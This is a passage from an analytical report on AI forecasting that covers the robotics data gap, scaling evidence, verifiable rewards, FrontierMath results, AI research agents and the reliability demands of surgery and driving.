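Teleoperation produces the data closest to what the model needs, because it is recorded on the robot itself. At Physical Intelligence, operators wear a pair of "leader" arms and steer the robot by moving their own arms. Jost Tobias Springenberg of the company estimates that collecting and selecting good data is more than half the work, according to AI Engineer, which hosted his 2025 talk. The main cost is labour. Eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data, as the roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI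 chatbots* (2025).

Chris Paxton, who writes the robotics blog It Can Think, guesses in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* that running 1,000 robots for a year to collect varied data would cost about a billion dollars. That is $114 per robot for every hour of the year, including idle hours. Teleoperated movements also tend to be slow, because the operator sees the scene with a delay and cannot feel what the robot touches. Generalist, a company that trains robot models mainly on other data, cites this slowness as a reason to avoid teleoperation.

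Simulation produces robot data far faster. The robot company Figure taught its humanoid to walk by having a virtual copy try millions of times while a program rewarded good attempts. Figure said this gathered years of experience in a few hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that by September 2026 nearly every humanoid maker taught walking this way. The data shortage should therefore affect the survey's 5 km race less than its other robot tasks.

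Handling objects is harder to simulate. A virtual robot that moves at random may never hit a nail with a hammer, so it never earns a reward to learn from. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers addressed this by awarding points for partial progress, such as picking up the hammer. The robot learned the task after 50 hours of training but still held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and with better technique.

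Simulators reproduce friction and small deformations poorly. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Some researchers think that enough variety in simulations can make up for their imperfect physics. Ranjay Krishna and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated object handling in 94,200 different environments. Their model controlled a real robot well enough to put an apple on a plate. But they chose rigid and hinged objects, which simulators reproduce best, and left cloth and tight-fitting parts as open problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about the laundry milestone, which involves cloth, and the LEGO milestone, which involves tight-fitting parts. Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild,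 shares Krishna's optimism, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed do not.

Video of people doing physical tasks is plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including many clips of people cooking and folding laundry. But exact finger positions in three dimensions are hard to recover from a flat picture, and he does not expect anyone to solve this problem in the foreseeable future. Video also doesn't record how much force people apply. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work with cameras in the cleaners' caps and sell the recordings. Such footage shows the hands from a better angle but still contains no touch data.

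Generalist gives people wearable pincers that record small movements as well as pictures, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Wearers work at normal speed and can feel the object, and the company does not need a robot for each worker. AI-generated video would be even cheaper, but Li, a technology blogger, points out that it is weakest on contact and deformation, so a generated shirt may crease in ways that real cloth would not.

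Robots already in commercial use could provide data as they work. Factories had over four million industrial robots in 2023, but most repeat one motion in one place, and Goldberg says their owners save little of the data. He prefers the example of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Five or six machines running nonstop for four years would record about as much. Customers pay for the sorting, so the data costs little extra. But a robot has to be useful before anyone will pay for it, and it may need a lot of data to become useful.

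### How large the datasets are

The table converts the known sizes into years of non-stop recording, at 8,766 hours a year.

| Dataset | Date | Size | Years | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | About 1 million attempts | – | 22 types of robot, from 21 institutions |
| Physical Intelligence | 2025 | Over 10,000 hours | 1.1 | Teleoperated robots |
| Gemini Robotics (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | As few as 100 demonstrations per task | – | Extra training for single tasks |
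| Ambi Robotics | 2025 | 22 years | 22 | Robots sorting packages |
| Scale AI | 2025 | Over 100,000 hours | 11 | Several methods |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 hours | 31 | People wearing recording devices |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 hours | 57 | People wearing recording devices |
| NVIDIA, GR00T N1.7 | 2026 | 20,854 hours | 2.4 | Video of people |
| ABC-130K | 2026 | 3,500 hours | 0.4 | Robots doing tasks |

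The Open X-Embodiment figures come from the website Live in the Future, the Physical Intelligence total from daily.dev's summary of a company talk, and the Scale AI total from IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. NVIDIA's total comes from Yan's *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*. The Gemini Robotics entry covers only the last stage of training, so it is not comparable with the others.

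Most of the large totals for robot data come from the companies that collected it. ABC-130K is the largest dataset of robots at work that anyone can download, according to Understanding AI. Generalist's collection is more than 140 times as large, so outsiders cannot repeat an experiment at that scale.

Generalist's recordings also contain no robots. The company compared its data with the largest robotics datasets when it announced GEN-0 in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. When it announced GEN-1 five months later, it explained that both models had learned first from recordings of people wearing devices, and that robot data was added only afterwards for particular tasks. If only hours with a robot count, the largest collection in the table is Ambi's 22 years of package sorting.

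### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's editorial compares robot data with the text and images used to train large vision-language models. A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view all of that material. The largest dataset of robot video with matching motor commands held about one year of data, which a group of people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take another 100,000 years.

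The editorial does not give the calculation, but other plausible inputs produce a similar figure. Suppose a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a person reads 330 tokens a minute, or roughly 250 words, without ever sleeping:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 330 ≈ 45 billion minutes ≈ 86,000 years

Suppose 10,000 robots each work 12 hours a day. Because they all record at once, they gather 10,000 × 12/24 = 5,000 years of experience every year, and match the reader's 86,000 years in about 17 years.

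The size of the fleet and the value of each hour of robot experience are both guesses. If *N* robots work half of each day, and an hour of their experience teaches as much as *v* hours of reading, the wait in years is 86,000 ÷ (0.5 × *N* × *v*).

| Robots | An hour is worth 0.1 hours of reading | Worth 1 hour | Worth 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,720 years | 172 years | 17 years |
| 10,000 | 172 years | 17 years | 1.7 years |
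| 100,000 | 17 years | 1.7 years | 2 months |

The answers range from two months to more than 1,700 years, so the data gap alone hardly narrows the range of reasonable forecasts.

A growing fleet narrows that range a great deal. A fleet that starts at 1,000 robots and doubles every year reaches 86,000 years of experience in its eighth year, and ten times that amount in its eleventh. With a fixed fleet of 1,000, needing ten times as much data adds more than 1,500 years. The growth rate therefore matters more than the exact size of the gap, but growth at this rate requires funding for a fleet of 128,000 robots by the eighth year.

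In November 2025, Generalist was adding 10,000 hours of recordings a week, or about 60 years of experience a year. At that pace, collecting 86,000 years of experience would take about 1,400 years, roughly a seventieth of the wait Goldberg had suggested three months earlier. This comparison holds only if recordings of people can replace recordings of robots.

Paxton got a much shorter estimate by combining sources of data. He set a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's Llama 2 language model. At ten useful tokens a second, one robot would take about 6,300 years to collect that much, which he raised to 70,000 to allow for downtime and wasted footage. He then divided by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, which gave 0.7 years.

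The last two steps are optimistic. If each robot-year comes with ten simulated years and ten years of human video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, and the wait is 3.3 years. Dividing by 100 makes sense only if simulation and video multiply each other's value. Paxton acknowledges that they may not, especially if the hard part is the contact between the gripper and the object.

### Whether more data brings predictable gains

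A language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its training data grows, so developers can estimate the benefit of more data in advance. A similar curve for robots would help forecasters estimate how much an hour of robot data improves performance. Sartor and Thompson (2024) looked for one by combining results from 327 research papers, and found that robot models improve with more data, larger networks and more computing power. Their analysis is independent of the companies selling robots, but published papers probably over-represent methods that worked.

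Generalist ran a more controlled test. It trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of its data, gave each version the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well it predicted the next movements in recordings it had not seen. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here *D* is the number of recordings, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. With an α of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, the error would fall predictably but slowly. Doubling the data would cut it by 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

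The network also had to be large enough to benefit from more data. Models with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six and seven billion kept improving.

A lower prediction error does not guarantee a better robot, since a small mistake during contact can ruin an otherwise accurate movement. Generalist therefore also ran blind comparisons on real robots and reported that those with more early training succeeded more often. The best versions reached 99% on some tasks, but they had also received more than 550 hours of task-specific data, compared with 5.6 hours for the others.

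For GEN-1, the company published success rates on three tasks:

| Task | No early training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The jump from 19% to 64% is good evidence that the recordings help, because the first column shows GEN-0 without them. The jump from 64% to 99% is much weaker evidence, because besides adding data for GEN-1, Generalist changed the training method, let the robots learn from their own attempts and improved the software that runs the model. Generalist says some tasks it tried did not reach these rates, so the three in the table are not a fair sample of what GEN-1 can do.

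In August 2026 the company tested how much a robot could learn from one example, with no further training. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the tasks as simple and short. The average success rate over ten of them was 59%, according to IoT Tech News. That is far below 99%, but if the rate kept rising, companies would no longer need to record hours of data for every new task.

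Physical Intelligence tested whether data from paying customers helps by training a laundry-folding model with and without recordings from one customer, Weave. The company reports that the recordings reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. This supports the idea that data from robots' work can improve them, though the evidence is one company's result for one customer and one job.

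None of these tests shows how a robot performs in an unfamiliar place. Physical Intelligence says its π0.5 model can do tasks lasting up to ten minutes in homes it has never seen, according to daily.dev's summary. This is the most relevant claim for housework, but an outside test of how often the robot succeeds would make it more convincing. Epoch AI found in 2026 that companies rarely demonstrate robots working in unfamiliar places. Most demonstrations use robots trained for a specific task and setting, and the robots used commercially to handle objects mostly do simple work in controlled places such as warehouses.

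The kind of data may matter more than the amount. *The Curse of Precision* cites research in which adding new settings and objects helped far more than repeating demonstrations in the same setting. It also distinguishes breadth, the ability to cope with new situations, from precision. For example, a robot can recognise any brick in any room and still be unable to press it into place. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robot research, says that nobody is likely to collect data for every task and that the gains from more data are inconsistent.

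### Whether computing power is the limit

Robot models might also lag because developers spend too little on computing. Epoch AI estimated that by August 2025 the largest robot models used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models in general. It based this on a comparison of trends in the two groups. For robots, it estimated the training compute of 26 models that had handled objects in real-world tests, then fitted a trend to the 14 that had been among the five largest of their time.

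Even that figure overstates the computing used to train robot models, because it includes the training of any language or vision model they are built on. The most computing used for robot training itself was about 10²³ operations, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. Grok 4, the largest model in Epoch's data, used 5,000 times more.

Many of the best robot models come from companies that also train much larger models, so these companies could evidently use more compute for robotics. Epoch concludes that they cannot yet do so effectively. It names scarce data as a key constraint and says hardware may be another. The compute figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Epoch bases its case for data on public commentary and private correspondence with roboticists, and its sample omits many models, including Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute. A robot also needs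 its next command within a fraction of a second, which favours small networks regardless of how much data exists.

Developers have since built bigger robot models. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes one with 552 billion parameters, almost 80 times as many as the seven-billion version of GEN-0. Epoch points out that companies already have the computing power to take advantage if data stops being the obstacle, so robots could then improve faster than their past record suggests. In that case, a forecaster who extended the past trend would give dates that were too late.

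### What roboticists disagree about

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects robots to improve themselves by collecting data as they work. In September 2025, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*) that his median date for robots that run a household entirely on their own is 2030. The same month, Goldberg told The Robot Report that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years. Both men know the field well and have founded companies whose prospects depend on their forecasts being right.

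They agree on more than their dates suggest. Goldberg accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He doubts that anyone can collect that data without first building robots by conventional engineering, in which people design and test separate modules for tasks such as planning a movement. Robots built this way can start paid work sooner, and the data they collect can then be used to train better models. Ambi's machines learned to stack packages after learning to sort them. But data from handling parcels may not help a robot much with handling shirts, so it is unclear how far this approach can extend to other skills.

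*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate on that claim from a robotics conference in May 2025. Daniela Rus of MIT argued for it, saying that equations cannot describe tasks like folding laundry, so robots must learn them from experience. Her colleague Russ Tedrake described robots that core and slice apples and had learned to recover from mistakes as their training data grew, without being programmed to do so. Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL argued against it, saying that real-world data is too scarce and physical tasks too varied for robots to copy the path of language models. Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT and on Billard's side, warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail. Tedrake said afterwards that robotics would probably need both data and models (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*).

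Other objections concern the comparison with text. Paxton treats robot data as much less informative than text because video is repetitive. He counted one useful token per frame, though a picture contains hundreds. Counting a hundred would have made his estimate a hundred times shorter. One of his readers asked whether each type of robot would need its own 2 trillion tokens, since different grippers pick up the same cup in different ways. Goldberg suspects that robots need more data than chatbots do. However, once GEN-1 had learned from people, it needed only about an hour of robot data for each of its published tasks, so robots may not need as much robot data as chatbots need text.

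It is also hard to say which recordings count as real robot experience. A reader of an essay by Levine pointed out that a robot trained by teleoperation learns how a person solves a problem while steering a robot, which may not be the best way for the robot to solve it. Michael (August 2026) suggests that general-purpose AI models might overtake the specialised robot models, which robotics companies mostly train on their own data. In that case, counting hours of robot data would be a poor way to predict milestone dates.

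Few milestones in the AI Impacts surveys require the general-purpose robot Goldberg has in mind. A company can record people folding shirts all day in one room, and a robot trained on the recordings may need little else to match a shop employee. House wiring involves different walls, tools and faults in every building, and only a trained electrician can demonstrate it properly. A shortage of data should therefore delay wiring much more than laundry, and the 2023 forecasts did put wiring much later. Full automation of labor would need recordings of every manual trade, or a robot that can learn a new trade from very few examples.

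## Why mathematics and code advance faster than laboratory science

Robots learn slowly partly because people have to record each example in real time. Laboratory science has a similar bottleneck even without robots, because someone has to run an experiment to test each idea. A computer can check a proof or test a program in seconds or minutes, so an AI model can attempt the same problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. This is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, although the 2023 respondents put mathematical research last on their list.

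### Learning from answers a computer can check

Researchers call a training signal from an automatic check a verifiable reward. In mathematics, the check can come from Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. One round of training works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model a theorem written in Lean's language.
2. The model writes 64 attempts at a proof, which differ because it makes some random choices as it writes.
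3. Lean checks each attempt. A valid proof earns a reward *r* of 1 and an invalid one earns 0.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward, r̄, from each attempt's reward.
5. The software adjusts the network to make attempts with a positive r − r̄ more likely and the others less likely.
6. The adjusted model moves on to another theorem.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts to prove a theorem, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. A valid proof earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If exactly one succeeds, the average reward is 1/64, so the valid proof scores about +0.98 and each failure about −0.02. If all 64 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need theorems that the model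 can prove some of the time.

Nobody has to know the proof in advance, so in principle this training can extend to problems mathematicians haven't solved. But Lean only checks a proof against the formal statement, so if someone translated the theorem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may establish a different statement.

For code, a test suite replaces Lean, and a program earns the reward by passing every test. This check is weaker because a program can pass them all and still fail in a situation the tests don't cover.

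Automatic checks also help when they aren't used to train a model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose programs and keeps those that score well. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969. But State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the field, points out that people chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and decided that the result mattered.

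### If each check took a week

Now suppose the model proposes new catalysts, and a laboratory needs a week to make and test each one. The table compares a month of this work with a month of one-minute computer checks.

| In 30 days | One-minute check | Week-long experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on one computer or laboratory bench | 43,200 | 4 |
| Trials on 1,000 computers or benches | 43.2 million | 4,000 |
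| Rounds in which the model can learn from the previous result | up to 43,200 | 4 |

If each experiment takes a week, a laboratory with one bench would need more than a year to run a single group of 64 attempts. Adding benches lets it run more attempts at once but doesn't shorten each round. With 1,000 benches, it still has to wait a week to learn whether the model's latest idea was an improvement.

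Experimental results can also be wrong. Suppose 1% of the proposed catalysts work, and the test detects 80% of those but wrongly passes 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 proposals, 80 working catalysts would pass along with 495 useless ones, so only 14% of the apparent successes would be real. A model trained on these results would mostly be rewarded for proposing useless catalysts unless the laboratory repeated its tests, which would take more weeks.

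These numbers are invented, and some laboratories can do much better by testing thousands of variants at once. Simulations and old data can also replace some new experiments. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the clearest AI breakthroughs in science have been concentrated in fields with plenty of existing data, such as structural biology and materials science. In those fields, scientists had already done many of the slow experiments.

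### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. Software can grade the answers. On Tier 4, the hardest level, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
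|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The 19% and 31% scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the 38% from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a final score of 98%. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

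The rise from 38% to 97.6% partly reflects a change in the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Faulty problems could have held down the earlier scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 18 problems. If all of them were among the 31 that Epoch left unchanged, it solved 58% of those, and the changes explain about 20 of the 60 percentage points.

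OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then used for testing, along with their solutions. This access does not appear to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had kept private, though the difference was not statistically significant. Astra scored too high to have solved only problems OpenAI had seen, so it must have solved nearly all the private ones too.

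A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument. The Decoder reports that mathematicians who read GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions were mostly positive, but that some found parts of the explanations imprecise.

### What forecasters expected of the benchmarks

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the LEAP panel's 2025 forecasts of scores on Tiers 1–3, the easier part of FrontierMath. The median expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. A model that solves almost all of Tier 4 would very probably exceed 75% on the easier tiers, which suggests the experts' forecast was about four years too late.

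Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many thought AI laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores.

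Forecasts for code show the same problem over longer periods. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score is only five problems out of 15, and a comment under the article points out that the leading models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two.

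### Proving theorems

People use the term "scientific discovery" for proving theorems, for analysing data or running machine-learning studies, and for finding facts that require physical experiments. AI systems have progressed at very different rates in these three activities.

OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten open mathematics problems. One result disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about when an algebraic structure determines the group it came from. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each.

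OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success. The announcement therefore shows what the model can do on its best problems, but not how often it succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured the success rate on a set of problems fixed beforehand. Bloom chose 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and each of five AI systems had $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean. Astra resolved about two of them (3%).

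The two results are compatible because an AI laboratory can try many problems and announce the ones it solves, so even a low success rate can produce remarkable theorems. That rate is still well short of the survey's theorem milestone, which requires producing publishable theorems routinely.

### Running a machine-learning study

A machine-learning study can be done entirely on a computer, but no program can reliably judge the quality of the finished paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two research questions from papers that were not yet public, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

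The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits. They debugged their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Reviewers from both original teams rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable ideas but abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, weak tests. They also left more than half of their model budget unused. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

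People supplied the research questions and set the budgets. During the runs they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. They gave no hints about promising approaches.

Before the runs, twelve collaborators predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck on errors, yet the agents fixed all but one. The collaborators were too pessimistic about engineering, where it is clear whether a program runs.

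The agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If an AI reviewer could judge research reliably, developers could use its verdicts as a training reward and perhaps make rapid progress. But Kirgis and colleagues had only bad papers to give the agents' reviewer, so they could not tell whether it recognised poor work or rejected everything.

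Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, including one of three that the company Sakana sent to a 2025 workshop. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because conference review is erratic. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted.

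### Finding facts that need experiments

In September 2026, Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*.

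If the group is right, people had done years of work before Claude did anything. It may still have added an important idea, but nobody can judge its share without knowing what the researchers told it and what they had already worked out. With a theorem, anyone can check the proof even while people disagree about who deserves credit.

Some examples of AI helping with physical science are less disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that design new proteins for medical use under high-level human guidance. Laboratories then have to test whether the proteins work.

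Laboratory testing limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a project needs 12 months of reading, planning and analysis and 24 months of experiments. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the total falls from 36 months to about 25, and even instant desk work would leave the 24 months of experiments. AI could save much more time by choosing better experiments. If half as many were enough, the project would take about 13 months with the faster desk work.

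Stanford HAI adds that scientists are unlikely to pay for tests of AI-generated ideas unless they have good reason to expect results. A model that produces thousands of plausible hypotheses may therefore speed up science less than one that produces ten good ones.

### Forecasts for scientific milestones

LEAP asked its panel about mathematics and medicine in August and September 2025. The figures below are the experts' median answers, from *Wave 2* (2025).

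| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |

The two rows measure different things, so the larger numbers for mathematics do not by themselves mean that experts expect it to advance faster. The panellists' reasons are more useful. Those who thought a Millennium problem would fall soon often mentioned that mathematics can be verified. Those who expected few AI-discovered drugs pointed to the years of trials and regulatory approval a drug needs after discovery.

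Experts disagreed widely about the Millennium problems, with the middle half of their answers for 2040 running from 30% to 81%. Several forecasters mentioned that AI systems could solve fewer than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, a figure that was out of date about a year later. Others argued that solving a Millennium problem requires new concepts, and that success on a benchmark doesn't show AI can produce them. The Erdős results give that argument some support.

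The rules of the Millennium Prize also affect the forecasts. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and LEAP author, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. Recognition took seven years for the only Millennium problem it has accepted as solved. Mayland therefore gave a probability of 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

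Even if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim is correct, LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", because a proof published in a suitable journal at the end of 2026 could not qualify until the end of 2028. But a correct proof would matter a great deal for the 2030 question.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) instead requires that an AI system solve the problem independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result, but it doesn't require Clay's approval. The median date is December 2035, with a quarter of the probability before 2030. Only 17 people have made forecasts, so this date deserves less weight than LEAP's.

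For drugs, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) were more optimistic than the experts, predicting a 45% share of sales in 2040. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI is cautious about 2030 because any drug that completes its trials by then is already in development. Epoch expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance proportionally less than the digital parts by that year.

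Forecasters do not seem to regard this bottleneck as permanent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a 10-year rise in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid AI progress. Such a rise would presumably require a great deal of successful laboratory work.

### Why respondents in 2023 dated research so late

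The 2023 respondents expected AI to produce a machine-learning paper in 2042, prove publishable theorems in 2045 and solve a long-standing mathematics problem in 2050. Their reasons have to be inferred, but the tasks share some obvious features.

All three require something new. In 2023, language models were best known for producing text that resembled their training data, so researchers had reason to doubt that the models could find a result nobody had written down. Reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering, later weakened this doubt, but Bengio and colleagues report that they became mainstream only after January 2025.

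Research projects are also long, and small errors add up. If a project has 200 steps and a machine gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of completing them all without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Automatic checks help here as well, because the machine can retry a step as soon as a check shows that it failed. But it may take months to discover that the research question was a poor choice.

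Forecasters had little precedent to extrapolate from. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can complete software tasks that take a person about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that the length of task they can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. Extending the trend backwards gives about three minutes for October 2023. A forecaster at that time would have had to extrapolate from tasks of about three minutes to a research paper that takes months.

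Survey respondents do not appear to have considered how easily a computer could check each kind of work. They expected machine-learning papers before publishable theorems, although Lean can check a proof and no comparable tool can check a paper. The results from 2026, several new theorems and two rejected papers, suggest the opposite order, but they are too few to show that the survey's order was wrong, especially since neither milestone has clearly been reached.

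### Whether the gains carry over to other fields

If verifiable rewards improve only the skills that a computer can check, rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence about progress in laboratory science, or in any work that depends on judgement. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree on this point. Most of the evidence for reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and they call for more tests in areas such as law and science.

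Some evidence suggests that the gains carry over to science. Bengio and colleagues show that one model answered both mathematics and PhD-level science questions better when it had more computing time to reason. But those science questions have known answers, unlike most questions that scientists run experiments to answer.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate whether a manager would accept AI output without changes. The study covered more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations, and most of the tasks have no answer key. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

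Reasoning systems spread during that period, so the results fit the idea that training on checkable problems helps elsewhere, but they don't establish it. The study separates the effect of a model's size from that of its release date, but it doesn't separate the effects of data and the several parts of training that can differ between newer and older models. Success also varied by field and was lowest on legal tasks, at 49.8% across all the models tested. An acceptable office document is much easier to produce than an original finding.

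Skill does not transfer fully even between mathematics and code. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The differences are small, and both models are strong in both subjects, so this is evidence only against perfect transfer.

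A better test would try newer models, trained more heavily on checkable problems, on the kind of open-ended research that Opus 4.8 failed. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this with more papers and with models including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Better grades would suggest that research judgement can improve along with mathematics and code. A comparable test in a laboratory would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

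## Why surgery and driving demand reliability that demonstrations do not show

A model that writes a faulty proof wastes a few minutes of computing time and can try again, but a surgical robot that cuts the wrong duct causes an injury that trying again won't undo. Surgery and driving therefore need machines that get nearly every step right for thousands of hours, while a demonstration only has to go well once. This may help explain why survey respondents in 2023 expected surgeons' work to be automated after 2053, later than any of the four robot tasks on their list.

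### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps, a machine gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. For a 20-step job, that chance is 67% if the machine gets each step right 98% of the time, and 98% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

If the machine catches and fixes a share *r* of its mistakes, its success rate at each step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

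| Success at each step | 20 steps, no repairs | 20 steps, nine mistakes in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 90% |
| 98% | 67% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.8% |

A robot that gets 98% of its steps right and corrects 90% of its mistakes does nearly as well as one that gets 99.9% right and corrects none.

The share of errors a machine can repair, *r*, depends on the task. For a proof that a computer can check, *r* is close to 1. A surgeon can pull out a badly placed needle and insert it again, but cannot undo a cut through an artery. The steps in a real task also aren't independent, because a smeared camera lens can spoil several at once and an early mistake can make later steps harder.

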